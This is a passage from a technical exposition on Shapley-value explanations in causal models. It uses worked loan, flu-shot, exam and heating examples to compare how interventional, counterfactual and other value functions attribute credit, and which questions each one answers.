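Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022), in *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*, had already defined a similar value for changes in the output of large computer systems. They also hold the unit's noise fixed, but they compare the inputs' observed values with their values at one earlier time, not with those of a whole population. One of their examples is a system that crashes when its load reaches 0.9. Three inputs add 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 to the load when they are on. All three were off at the earlier time and on when the system crashed.

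Switching off only one input would not have prevented the crash. But if we switch the inputs off one after another, the load eventually drops below 0.9, and the input we have just switched off gets the credit for that order. The input that adds 0.9 gets the credit in four of the six orders, and each of the other two gets it in one. The values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

### Counterfactual values for the two loan applicants

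Half of the population took the course and half has a high income. A's record leaves the "always" type with probability 1/3 and the "if trained" type with probability 2/3. The values of the coalitions for A are:

- v(∅) = 0, because we change nothing;
- v({course}) = 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, because half of the baseline persons did not take the course, and without it A would have lost the loan with probability 2/3;
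- v({income}) = 1/2, because half of the baseline persons have a low income, which always leads to a rejection;
- v({course, income}) = 1/2, because once we have set income, the course makes no difference.

The Shapley formula for two features gives

φ(course) = ½ (1/3 − 0) + ½ (1/2 − 1/2) = 1/6,

φ(income) = ½ (1/2 − 0) + ½ (1/2 − 1/3) = 1/3.

For B, only v({course}) is different. B must be an "always" type, whose income is high with or without the course, so v({course}) = 0. The course now gets ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1/2 − 1/2) = 0 instead of the misleading −0.125, and income gets 1/2.

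The 2/3 in A's calculation is the probability of necessity from the first loan calculation. Lee and colleagues note that when a binary cause and a binary outcome are both present, the natural total effect of the cause is its probability of necessity times the share of the population that lacks the cause. A cause that nearly everyone has therefore has a small natural total effect, even if the outcome depended on it.

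A's value of 1/6 for the course is an average of two different cases. If A is an "always" type, the true values are 0 for the course and 1/2 for income. If A is an "if trained" type, both are 1/4, and nobody in the example has a true value of 1/6 for the course.

### What the values sum to

By efficiency, the attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all features. For the counterfactual function, this is

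y − E[Y_{X(u′)}(u) | e],

the actual outcome minus the outcome we would expect for *this same individual* with baseline features. The lender's decision depends only on the features, so A with another person's features would get that person's decision. The expected outcome is 1/2, and the total for both A and B is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

When the outcome includes noise, we keep the individual's noise fixed in the comparison. In the savings example, A saved 9, including noise of 3, and the population average is 4. We would expect A to save 4 + 3 = 7 with a random person's features and A's own noise. The difference to explain is 9 − 7 = 2, of which we attribute 2/3 to the course and 4/3 to income.

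The interventional total was also 2, divided into 0.5 and 1.5. This is no coincidence. Suppose, as in that example, that the noise is additive and shares no hidden cause with the features, so that y = f(x) + ε. Then the expected outcome at baseline features is E[f(X)] + ε, and subtracting it from y removes ε:

f(x) + ε − (E[f(X)] + ε) = f(x) − E[f(X)].

The right-hand side also equals E[Y | do(x)] − E[Y]. Abduction changes how we divide the total between the course and income, but not the total itself. A saved 3 more than other people with the same features, and this difference is still not attributed to any feature.

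Parafita and colleagues expected a counterfactual value function to explain the whole gap between an individual's outcome and the population average. This one does not, at least when the features are the only players.

Sharma and colleagues write the missing part down explicitly. With y′ as the outcome at the reference time and x′ as the features at that time,

y − y′ = (sum of the attributions) + [Y_{x′}(u) − Y_{x′}(u′)].

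The term in square brackets is the difference the noise alone would make if the features stayed at their reference values. Sharma and colleagues consider it unavoidable when explaining a single observation. To keep it small, they recommend choosing a reference time with similar background conditions, such as the same hour or the same day of the week.

If the noise is not additive, the totals can differ. Suppose luck multiplies savings, so that Y = (2 + 4 × X2) × luck, where luck averages 1 and is independent of everything else. A's savings of 9 then imply a luck value of 1.5. With a random person's features, A would have saved 4 × 1.5 = 6 on average, so the features' total is 9 − 6 = 3 instead of 2. A high income raised A's savings more than it would raise most people's because A was lucky, and the counterfactual total includes this larger effect. Someone with the same features who saved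 only 3 would have a luck value of 0.5 and a total of 1.

### Which baseline

Lee and colleagues use a random member of the population as the baseline, but nothing in the idea of a counterfactual requires this. A's attributions change considerably with other choices:

| Baseline for A | Course | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random member of the population | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Random rejected applicant | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
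| No course and low income | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Random person who took the course | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All four rows use the same model, evidence and posterior for A's type. They differ because they compare A with different people. An applicant who wants to know what separates them from those who failed would probably prefer the second row.

The last row corresponds to a more general why query in Lee and colleagues' appendix, which also specifies what the listener already knows. For example, a patient with asthma does a hard workout and ends up in hospital. The workout is the better explanation for the doctor, who knows only about the asthma, and the asthma is the better one for the patient's gym partner, who knows only about the workout. Formally, we draw the baseline person only from units that fit the listener's knowledge. Someone who knows that A took the course compares A with others who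 took it, so the course gets no credit.

A population baseline also favours unusual causes. Lee and colleagues describe a fire that needs both lightning and oxygen. Suppose lightning is present 1% of the time and oxygen 99% of the time, independently. With a population baseline, lightning gets about 0.985 and oxygen about 0.005. If the baseline has neither lightning nor oxygen, each gets 1/2. Most people would find this equal weighting odd, although the fire did need both.

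Li and colleagues face the same choice in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The players are the agent's actions, and the baseline is another way of choosing them. A baseline of random actions shows how much an action contributed compared with acting at random, and a fixed reference policy shows the improvement over that policy. The agent's own policy shows whether this particular action mattered compared with what the agent usually does.

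A method can also be called "counterfactual" because of its baseline alone. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that Shapley values get their counterfactual interpretation from the distribution of replacement values. Its method is ordinary SHAP with a distribution chosen for the particular model and input. It does not infer an individual's noise, unlike the similarly named counterfactual Shapley values of Lee and colleagues.

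### What counts as evidence

Abduction can use the features alone or both the features and the outcome. The choice makes no difference for the lender's model, because A's income already determines the decision. It matters when we explain a real-world outcome that the features do not fully determine.

In the earlier example, 90% of borrowers with high incomes repay, as do 60% of those with low incomes. Assume that income and repayment have no hidden common cause, and that a higher income never makes anyone default. *Conditional Counterfactual Causal Effect for Individual Attribution* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for both kinds of evidence. If we know only that a borrower has a high income, the effect of having a high instead of a low income is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If we also know that the borrower repaid, the effect is 1 − 0.6/0.9 = 1/3. For a high-income borrower who defaulted,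 it is 0, because they would also have defaulted with a low income.

The 0.3 is the average of the other two figures, weighted by the shares of high-income borrowers who repay and default. It is a good forecast before the loan is due. Afterwards, using it assigns a high income the same value for a borrower who defaulted as for one who repaid, even though the income did not prevent the default.

Evidence can also include events that happened after the outcome. Zhao and colleagues, for example, allow evidence that a customer who bought a product later bought equipment to go with it. Ordinary studies of treatment effects usually avoid adjusting for a consequence of the treatment because doing so can distort the estimate. *Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation* (2024) therefore distinguishes such evidence from covariates, which are fixed before the treatment. In abduction, the consequences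 of a cause can properly be used to infer the individual's noise. A's high income is a consequence of the course for some types, and observing it rules out the "never" type.

A complete record makes abduction simpler. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) studies individuals for whom we know the value of every variable in the model, including the outcome, and assumes that the noise terms are independent. Given the values of its direct causes, each variable is then evidence only about its own noise term. In the loan example, the course reveals the coin, and income provides all the evidence we have about the type. If some values are missing, one observation may be evidence about several noise terms. For example, the absence of a fire could be due to a missing match or missing oxygen.

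### Whether the other features respond

When we take the course away from A, the definition of Lee and colleagues lets A's income change as a result. We could instead hold the remaining features at their actual values and use

v(Z) = E[Y(u) − Y_{Z(u′), x_rest}(u)],

with u′ and u drawn as before. The course then has no effect on either applicant, because the lender does not read it and income can no longer respond. It gets 0, and income gets 1/2, for both A and B.

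These are the marginal Shapley values whenever we explain a model whose output depends only on its inputs and use the population as the baseline. Once we have fixed every input, the individual's noise cannot affect the output, so abduction adds nothing. Heskes and colleagues point out that marginal values can represent only direct effects. For a deterministic model, then, counterfactual values are distinctive because the individual's noise determines how the other features respond.

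Counterfactual Shapley values do not measure a pure total effect either. Lee and colleagues work through a linear model in which X1 affects Y both directly, with strength α, and through X2. The effect of X1 on X2 has strength γ and that of X2 on Y has strength β. All the noise terms average zero. For an individual with X1 = x1, the value of X1 is

½ (α + βγ) x1 + ½ α x1.

The first half is the total effect, from the order in which X1 changes first, and the second half is the direct effect, from the order in which we set X2 first. A's 1/6 for the course is likewise the average of a total effect of 1/3 and a direct effect of 0.

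Lu and colleagues keep the two kinds of effect separate, with a posterior total effect that lets later variables respond and a posterior direct effect that holds them fixed. Both condition on the individual's evidence. Lu and colleagues prove, assuming no confounding and a further independence condition, that if every path from one cause to the outcome passes through a second cause, the second has at least as large a total effect. In their example, an unhealthy diet leads to heart disease, which leads to high blood pressure, so heart disease has at least as large a total effect on high blood pressure as the diet does. The loan example follows the same pattern, since A would have lost the loan with probability 2/3 without the course and with probability 1 on a low income.

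Lu and colleagues want to find the origin of the chain instead. They define a root cause as something that could change this individual's outcome and does not merely pass on the effect of something else. The course is the root cause if A is an "if trained" type, because A's high income came from it, and income is the root cause if A is an "always" type. The course is therefore the only root cause of A's approval with probability 2/3, and income is the only one with probability 1/3, which reverses the ranking from the counterfactual Shapley values.

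### Whether noise terms are players

Another way to trace credit back to its origin is to make the noise terms the players instead of the features. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (2019) does this for unusual values of a target variable. It substitutes the equations into one another until the target is a function of noise terms alone, then uses Shapley values to divide among those terms a score for how unusual the target is. Some contributions can be negative, since an extreme value at one point in the system can make the target less extreme. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) describes the same approach and notes that it also needs a baseline, which is reference noise drawn from the usual noise distribution.

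*Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* (Strobl, 2023) applies the idea to medicine. In its example, a man loses his wife in a car accident, becomes depressed, starts drinking and develops cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. If the features are the players, drinking gets part of the credit for harm that began with the wife's death. If the players are the noise terms instead, the term for drinking covers only the drinking that his depression does not account for. Strobl measures the contribution of a set of noise terms by comparing the patient's probability of disease with the average probability after redrawing those terms from the population and keeping the others fixed.

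Strobl also considers backtracking counterfactuals. To suppose that A's income had been low, the usual method keeps the noise and replaces the equation for income, so A still took the course but has a low income. Backtracking keeps all the equations and changes the noise, so we would look for a different coin result or type that would have produced the low income. Several changes may do this, so the method also needs a rule for how likely each alternative is, given the actual noise.

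Strobl assumes that a patient's record reveals all the noise terms exactly. A's record does not, so we average over the two remaining types as before. A loses the loan with probability 1/3 if we redraw only the coin, 1/4 if we redraw only the type, and 1/2 if we redraw both. The coin therefore gets 7/24 and the type gets 5/24. These still add up to 1/2, but the coin, which decided whether A took the course, now gets more than the noise behind A's income.

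The result for B is worse. The coin gets −1/8 and the type gets 5/8, the same values that the interventional function gave to the course and income. The coin's value is negative because in half of the orders we redraw B's type before the coin, and for a person of random type, not having the course lowers the chance of a loan. The course got zero under Lee and colleagues' definition because B remained an "always" type. Once the type is a player, the calculation again includes people whom B's record rules out. Parafita and colleagues' extra player avoids this problem because it adds only the outcome's own noise, but their value function already averages over the noise in the features.

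## When interventional and counterfactual values agree and when they differ

Interventional and counterfactual Shapley values differ for both loan applicants, but they are identical for many models. One group of these models covers most everyday uses of attribution software, and the reasons the values agree also explain when they differ.

### Inputs that do not cause one another

Suppose that the output is a deterministic function f of the features and that no feature causes another. The features may still be correlated, for example because they share a hidden cause.

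The two value functions are awkward to compare because an interventional coalition contains the features we keep and a counterfactual one the features we change. We can get around this with the dual of a game:

v*(S) = v(N) − v(N without S).

When feature i joins S in the dual game, it contributes what it would contribute in the original game by joining all the other features outside S. Its contribution in any order of the dual game therefore equals its contribution in the reverse order of the original game. The Shapley value averages over all orders, so it is the same in both games.

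For the counterfactual value function, the actual outcome Y(u) appears in both v(N) and v(N without S) and cancels. This leaves

v*(S) = E[Y_{X_rest(u′)}(u)] − E[Y_{X(u′)}(u)].

In the first term, the features outside S take the baseline person's values, while the features in S follow their own equations. No feature causes another, so those in S stay at the individual's values x_S and the output is f(x_S, X_rest(u′)). In the second term every feature takes the baseline person's value. Hence

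v*(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)] − E[f(X)].

This is the marginal value function minus a constant, and the constant cancels in every contribution. The interventional function also reduces to the marginal one here, because setting the features in S does not affect the others. Marginal, interventional and counterfactual Shapley values are therefore equal.

Observational values can still differ from the other three, since they also give credit for a correlation that comes from a hidden common cause.

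Two games can look very different and still have the same Shapley values, as with a bank described in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*. The bank checks the credit records of male applicants only and rejects everyone else, so it approves only men with good credit. It rejects a woman with bad credit. Suppose half of all applicants are men and, independently, half have good credit.

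| Coalition | Interventional value function | Counterfactual value function |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 |
| Gender | 0 | 0 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | −1/4 |

In the interventional game, whichever feature joins first lowers the approval rate from 1/4 to 0. In the counterfactual game, changing one feature would not have got her the loan, so the whole effect comes when the second feature changes too. Each feature gets −1/8 in both games.

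This even split conflicts with the paper that introduced the framework, which argues that her gender caused the rejection and her credit did not, because the bank never looked at her credit record. The paper's method gets this result by holding some intermediate events fixed, such as the fact that she never failed a credit check. So even when interventional and counterfactual values agree, neither is guaranteed to be the right explanation.

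The assumptions of this derivation always hold for a model-level explanation of a deterministic program, where we can set each input without changing the others. A marginal explanation of a deterministic neural network is therefore counterfactual. If a program draws random numbers as it runs, we must fix the random seed, which then acts as the unit's noise. *Shapley Explanations* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. It lists KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP values, among the methods for answering counterfactual questions about a model, because the model contains everything needed to answer them.

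The review's advice is less safe for questions about the world. Its chart for choosing a value function leads to the interventional one for both interventional and counterfactual questions. The review requires a full SCM for counterfactual questions, but this extra causal knowledge doesn't help if we then average over the whole population, as we saw with B's −0.125 for the course.

### Linear equations

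The features can also cause one another without the values coming apart, provided that the equations are linear. Take the model from the previous section,

X1 = U1, X2 = γX1 + U2, Y = αX1 + βX2 + U3,

with independent noise terms that average zero. Consider a person with features x1 and x2.

Under the interventional value function, v(∅) = 0. Setting X1 to x1 for everyone raises the average of X2 to γx1, so v({1}) = (α + βγ)x1. Setting X2 leaves X1 alone, so v({2}) = βx2, and setting both gives v({1,2}) = αx1 + βx2. The credit for X1 is

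½ (α + βγ)x1 + ½ [(αx1 + βx2) − βx2] = (2α + βγ)x1 / 2.

This equals the counterfactual credit from the previous section, and the interventional and counterfactual values also agree for every coalition. Replacing x1 with a baseline person's value x1′ lowers Y by (α + βγ)(x1 − x1′), which averages (α + βγ)x1 because x1′ has mean zero. Replacing X2 lowers Y by βx2 on average, and replacing both lowers it by αx1 + βx2 on average. X2 gets the rest of the total, βx2 − βγx1/2. If α = 0, X1 gets βγx1/2, which is the causal Shapley value that Heskes and colleagues derive for a model that uses only X2.

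With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 0.5, a person with x1 = 2 and x2 = 3 gets 3 for X1 and 5 for X2, whether their outcome is 10 or 6. The noise U3 is 2 in the first case and −2 in the second, but it cancels, as it did in the savings example. Li and colleagues use the same cancellation in reinforcement learning to remove random variation in rewards from the credit for an action.

The interventional and counterfactual calculations give the same effect for changing X1 but different predicted outcomes. If X1 had been 0 instead of 2, the person with an outcome of 10 would have had 6, and the person with 6 would have had 2. Under an intervention that sets X1 to 0 for everyone, the average outcome is 0. In each case, changing X1 from 2 to 0 lowers the outcome by 4.

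Cai and Kuroki (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Linear Structural Equation Models*, derive the general formulas. Let τ be the total effect of X on Y, which is 2 for X1 in the example. Setting X to x0 gives an average outcome of

μ_y + τ(x0 − μ_x),

where μ_y and μ_x are the population averages. For people with an observed record r, the corresponding counterfactual average is

μ_{y·r} + τ(x0 − μ_{x·r}),

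where the averages now cover only people with that record. Both formulas contain the same τ, and they hold even if X and Y share a hidden cause. A hidden common cause makes τ harder to estimate, but in a linear model it does not separate the two kinds of value. *Counterfactual Reasoning with Disjunctive Knowledge in a Linear Structural Equation Model* (2017) adds that the total effect does not depend on the value of X from which we start.

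### Effects that vary from unit to unit

Linearity matters here because it makes the effect of a given change the same for every unit. To see why that is enough, write z for the individual's actual values of the features in Z. Measured from v(∅), the interventional value of Z is

E[Y_z(u) − Y_{Z(u)}(u)], with u from P(U).

The counterfactual value is

E[Y_z(u) − Y_{Z(u′)}(u)], with u from P(U | e) and u′ from P(U).

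Both expressions average the effect of moving from starting values to z, with the starting values distributed as they are in the population. If the effect depends only on the starting and final values, the two averages are equal.

If the effect also depends on the unit, two differences between the expressions matter. First, the interventional value averages the effect over all units, while the counterfactual value averages it only over units that fit the record. Second, the interventional expression takes the starting values from the same unit whose outcome we compute, while the counterfactual expression takes them from another unit.

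An effect can vary between units in several ways. In the loan example, the hidden type determines whether the course raises a person's income at all, so the noise in the link between the features is not additive. Even with additive noise, the effect can vary if the outcome is a curved function of the features. Suppose that X1 is a heating setting, in degrees above or below the usual one, and that the weather adds U2 degrees. The room is then X2 = X1 + U2 degrees away from a comfortable temperature, and discomfort is Y = X2². If X1 and U2 are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, average discomfort is 2.

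On two days the heating is one degree above the usual setting. On the sunny day the weather adds another degree, so the room is two degrees too warm and discomfort is 4. On the cold day the weather takes a degree away, so the room is comfortable and discomfort is 0.

| Value | Sunny day: heating | Sunny day: room temperature | Cold day: heating | Cold day: room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
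| Interventional | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Running the heating one degree higher every day would leave average discomfort at 2, so its interventional value is zero on both days. But the extra degree made the sunny day worse and the cold day better, and counterfactual values reflect this because they hold the day's weather fixed.

Interventional and counterfactual values can differ even when only one unit fits the record. Suppose that half of all applicants take a course, that everyone who takes it ends up with a high income and nobody else does, and that a lender requires both the course and a high income. Only one unit then fits the record of a successful applicant. The interventional function gives the course 1/2 and income 0, because raising everyone's income without changing who takes the course would get nobody else approved. The counterfactual function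 gives each 1/4, because this applicant would have been refused without the course and would also have been refused with a low income.

The interventional calculation measures the effect of giving a feature to people who may lack it, while the counterfactual calculation measures the effect of removing it from someone who has it. When no feature causes another, averaging over all orders removes this difference, as the dual game shows. In this example, the course causes income, and the difference remains.

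### A flu shot that did not work

Noise in the outcome itself produces a larger disagreement in an example from Lee and colleagues. A patient gets a flu shot and still catches the flu. The shot never causes flu, and it prevents it in most people. With Y = 1 for catching the flu, the population consists of three types:

| Type | Share | Without the shot | With the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected by the shot | 90% | flu | no flu |
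| Ill either way | 1% | flu | flu |
| Healthy either way | 9% | no flu | no flu |

One person in ten gets the shot, regardless of type. (Lee and colleagues code the flu as Y = 0, but with their probabilities the shot would then cause flu in 90% of people. Coding it as 1 fits their description and leaves their attributions unchanged.)

If everyone got the shot, 1% would catch the flu. If nobody did, 91% would. In the population as it is, the rate is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.82. The shot is the only feature, so its interventional Shapley value for the patient is

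0.01 − 0.82 = −0.81.

The observational value is the same, because the people who got the shot are a fair sample of everyone.

To compute the counterfactual value, we first infer the patient's type from what we observed (abduction). The patient had the shot and caught the flu, which only happens to the "ill either way" type, so the patient would have been ill without the shot too. Changing the shot to any baseline value therefore doesn't change the outcome, and the shot's counterfactual value is 0.

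The patient is ill, so Y = 1, its highest possible value. The shot therefore cannot have lowered Y in this case, yet its interventional value is strongly negative. The patient's outcome is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18 above average, so we would have to attribute 0.99 to noise to get from −0.81 to 0.18.

With a single feature, the two values are easy to compare term by term, and Lee and colleagues write both as averages over baseline values x′:

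- interventional: the effect of changing x′ to x, averaged over people who actually had x′;
- counterfactual: the same effect, averaged over people who share the individual's feature *and* outcome.

The patient's interventional value is 0.9 × (−0.9). The 0.9 is the share of people who did not get the shot, a group that does not include the patient, and −0.9 is the average effect the shot would have had on that group.

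The same model gives values for everyone else:

| Person | Interventional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Shot, caught the flu | −0.81 | 0 |
| Shot, stayed healthy | −0.81 | −0.818 |
| No shot, caught the flu | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| No shot, stayed healthy | 0.09 | 0 |

A person who got the shot and stayed healthy is of the protected type with probability 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.909, so the counterfactual value is 0.9 × (−0.909) = −0.818. The interventional value is the same as the patient's.

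Interventional Shapley values usually explain a deterministic model, and the flu example is not deterministic. Lee and colleagues address this in a note by adding flu status as a second feature and explaining a model that copies it, which makes the output deterministic. The shot's interventional value then halves to −0.405, because in one of the two orders flu status is already fixed when the shot joins, but the shot's counterfactual value is still 0. This change only moves the noise from the outcome into the link between the two features.

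### Sleep, study habits and an exam

Hidden common causes are harmless in linear models, but they matter when they also determine how large an effect is. In another example from Lee and colleagues, half of the students taking an exam have good study habits, which nobody records. These students sleep well the night before, and the others sleep badly. Regardless of habits or sleep, a quarter of all students get a low score and a quarter get a high score. The remaining half get a high score if they have good habits or sleep well. A student does well in the class (Y = 1) exactly when the score is high.

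Take a student who slept well, got a high score and did well in the class. Half of all students do well, so v(∅) = 0.5 for the interventional function. If everyone slept well, three quarters would, so v({sleep}) = 0.75. Giving everyone a high score makes v({score}) and v({sleep, score}) both 1. The Shapley formula gives

φ(sleep) = ½ (0.75 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.125,

φ(score) = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.75) = 0.375.

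The observational function has the same four values here, because three quarters of the students who do sleep well get a high score.

In this model, only students with good habits sleep well, so abduction infers from the student's good sleep that they have good habits. Sleep makes no difference to the score for such students, so changing this student's sleep has no effect and v({sleep}) = 0. Replacing the score with a random student's score lowers the chance of doing well from 1 to 1/2, and so does replacing both features. Sleep therefore gets 0, and the score gets 0.5. The study habits get no credit because they are not among the features, even though they are the reason a bad night's sleep would not have lowered the student's score.

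A student who slept badly, got a low score and did badly in the class makes the contrast sharper:

| Value | Slept well, high score: sleep | Slept well, high score: score | Slept badly, low score: sleep | Slept badly, low score: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 0.125 | 0.375 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Interventional | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 0.5 | −1/6 | −1/3 |

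The second student has poor habits, and there is a 2/3 chance that a good night's sleep would have led to a high score. Yet the interventional function assigns no blame to this student's bad sleep, while it credits the first student's good sleep, which made no difference. Both errors occur because the interventional value reflects how the student's own amount of sleep would affect the students who slept differently. If everyone slept badly, sleep would change only for students with good habits, who would lose nothing by it. If everyone slept well, sleep would change only for students with poor habits, and half of them would benefit.

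### In defence of the population average

The value −0.81 correctly describes the shot's effect across the population. Giving everyone the shot would cut the flu rate from 82% to 1%, a fall of 81 percentage points. A health service deciding whether to offer the shot needs this number, and the patient's value of 0 would be useless to it.

Like the 0.3 for borrowers with high incomes, the number is also a good forecast before the outcome is known. Among people who got the shot, 1% have a counterfactual value of 0 and 99% have −0.818, which averages −0.81. This relationship holds for a single feature that shares no hidden cause with the outcome, but not in the loan example. Everyone there with A's features has a counterfactual value of 1/6 for the course, so their average is also 1/6, while the interventional value is 0.125.

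Defenders of interventional values can add that a trial can measure the average effect of a shot, but usually not its effect on one patient. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) considers Ann, who took a medicine and is healthy, and notes that even perfect knowledge of the medicine's average effects would generally not settle whether she is healthy because of it. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) cites John Stuart Mill's 1843 remark that the effects of causes are easier to study than the causes of effects.

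But a question about one patient concerns the causes of effects. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) describes the same problem in court, where epidemiologists testify about groups and the judge has to decide about one person. It says such evidence is at best indirectly relevant to the individual case. Lu and colleagues likewise hold that we should not attribute an individual's outcome to something that would not have changed it, whatever its average effect. By that standard, the shot does not help explain why this patient is ill.

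For some purposes both numbers are useful. *A nonparametric projection-based estimator for the probability of causation* (2018) studies diarrhoea among children in Kenya and estimates how likely it is that exposure to bacteria caused a child's illness. The average effect shows in which groups exposure causes illness on average, while the probability of causation shows in which groups the exposure, rather than something else, made the children ill.

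The −0.81 is misleading when listed beside "flu shot" among the reasons this patient fell ill. A reader would naturally conclude that the shot had worked against the illness but something else had overcome it, when the shot had no effect. A reader could also wrongly conclude from the counterfactual 0 that the shot is not worth having. If each winter's luck is independent of the last, the shot will still cut the patient's risk next year from 91% to 1%.

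## Which questions each kind of explanation answers

People who ask about a model's output want to know different things, as the health service and the flu patient do. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) compares the marginal, observational and interventional value functions and concludes that none is better in general, because each is right for a different question. The same holds for value functions that use abduction, which the paper does not consider.

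### Five questions about one rejection

Suppose a third applicant in the loan example, C, did not take the course, has a low income and did not get the loan. C can ask at least five questions about the course.

| Question | What answers it | Causal knowledge needed | Answer for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model read this input? | Marginal value function | None | No |
| What would the model output if I typed in another value? | Running the model on the new input | None | Still a rejection |
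| What happens on average if people change this feature? | Interventional value function | A causal graph and suitable data | The approval rate rises from 1/4 to 3/4 |
| Would this decision have been different for me had this fact been different? | Counterfactual value function | The full SCM | Yes, with probability 2/3 |
| What should I change now to get a different decision? | A search over possible actions | At least a causal graph, plus the cost of each action | Take the course, if a 2/3 chance is worth the cost |

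A nonzero marginal Shapley value proves that the model uses the input, but a zero does not prove that the model ignores it. In a linear model, an input's marginal Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An applicant with an exactly average income therefore gets zero for income even if the model uses nothing else. To show that a model ignores an input, we have to vary the input for many applicants and check that the output never changes.

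Interventional values can mislead here in the other direction, because they give C −0.125 for a course that does not appear in the lender's formula. Watson finds the same difference when auditing an approximation of COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Race gets more credit under the interventional function, which adds the effects that Watson assumes race has on other inputs, such as the number of prior offences. Watson considers marginal values best suited to this audit because its purpose is to find out what the model has learned.

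C only has to run the model to find out what it would output for another value. The model also rejects an application with "course taken" and the same low income. The interventional function would wrongly give 3/4 because it lets the course affect incomes.

A city considering paying for the course needs to know its average effect, 1/2. It can't get this effect from a list of interventional Shapley values, which are 0.125 for people who took the course and −0.125 for people who did not. Judged by marginal values, the course would look useless. If ambitious people had signed up more often, the observational values for the course would also include the effect of their ambition. Sarpong and Commey warn that confusing attributions with causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

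C may instead want to know whether the course would have changed this decision. Given C's record, C is an "if trained" type with probability 2/3 and a "never" type with probability 1/3, so the course would have led to a loan with probability 2/3. The population figure of 3/4 is too high for C because it includes "always" types. C's counterfactual Shapley value for the course is only −1/6 because it also averages over both orders and over baseline persons.

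*Revisiting Shapley Values* (2022), a master's thesis, is inconsistent about which method suits such questions. The chart in *Shapley Explanations*, which comes from the thesis, leads from these questions to the interventional function, but the thesis's later chapter *Discussion* recommends recursive Shapley values instead. Recursive Shapley values give credit to the links in a causal graph and require the equations behind those links.

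Few people state their question precisely enough to pick a row of the table. *We need to explain our explanations* calls for research on how to choose the settings of a Shapley explanation based on a user's question.

### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, draw a similar line between questions about the likely effects of an intervention and questions about the causes of an outcome that has already occurred. They illustrate the difference with a 2014 lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court ruled for Pfizer. It was willing to consider the first claim only for the highest dose, 80 mg, and it found that the two women whose cases it examined closely had not shown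 the second.

Dawid and Musio sort the questions one could ask about one of these women, Juanita, into four kinds:

- Forecasting: she has started taking Lipitor. Is she likely to develop diabetes?
- Backcasting: she has diabetes. Did she take Lipitor?
- Decision: she is considering Lipitor. Should she take it?
- Attribution: she took Lipitor and developed diabetes. Was it because of the Lipitor?

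The first three questions depend on the probability of an unknown event, which we can estimate from suitable data, at least in principle. In the attribution question, we already know both events, and the only unknown is whether one caused the other.

Bayes's theorem cannot settle whether a cause made a difference to an outcome, though *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* finds in Laplace the idea that it can. The theorem only does backcasting, which means turning the probability of an effect given a cause into the probability of the cause given the effect. We can use it to calculate how likely it is that Juanita took Lipitor, but we could be certain that she did without knowing whether it made any difference.

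Courts sometimes frame the attribution question as a "but for" test: but for the Lipitor, would she have developed diabetes? C's question about the course has the same form. The probability of necessity is the chance that a cause passes this test. Dawid (2014) argues in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* that some form of counterfactual reasoning seems unavoidable for such questions, though not for questions about the effects of causes.

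Someone still has to choose a baseline to compare the actual case with. Juanita took 80 mg of Lipitor a day for three years, and the baseline could be no Lipitor, 40 mg a day, or two years instead of three.

We also have to decide which other facts may change. Dawid and Musio describe lawsuits in which American states claimed health costs from tobacco companies that had kept quiet about the dangers of smoking. Had the companies spoken up, many smokers would have quit and lived longer, and their extra years might have cost the health services more, so the companies' silence may have saved the states money. The states' claim makes sense only if we imagine people living exactly as long as they did but in better health. An SCM can represent this as a direct effect that holds each person's lifespan at its actual value, just as we held A's income fixed after taking away the course, although Dawid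 and Musio doubt that it can. But a court can't learn from the equations that this is the comparison it needs. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid complains more broadly that SCMs work fine for effects of causes but leave too many ambiguities for causes of effects.

The but-for test also works poorly when an outcome has several causes. For the woman the bank rejected, neither gender nor credit passes the test on its own, although each has a counterfactual Shapley value of −1/8. A feature can therefore have a nonzero counterfactual Shapley value even if changing it alone would not have changed the decision. Dawid and Musio restrict their analysis to a single possible cause, and they doubt that anyone yet has a mature account of legal cases with several causes.

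### Other methods called "counterfactual"

Most of what the machine-learning literature calls a counterfactual explanation involves neither an SCM nor abduction. It is the result of a search for the nearest input with a different output. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, write the search as

minimise dist(x, x′) subject to h(x′) ≥ 0.5,

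where x is the rejected application, x′ is the altered one and h is the model's score. The idea borrows from the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed counterfactuals by considering the closest possible world in which the supposition is true. The search reverses the direction of the question. A but-for question starts from a changed cause and asks about the outcome, whereas the search starts from the outcome we want and looks for inputs that produce it.

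For C, the nearest approved application is the same one with a high income. This describes the model correctly but leaves out the course, because a search that treats features as independent won't change an input that doesn't affect the output.

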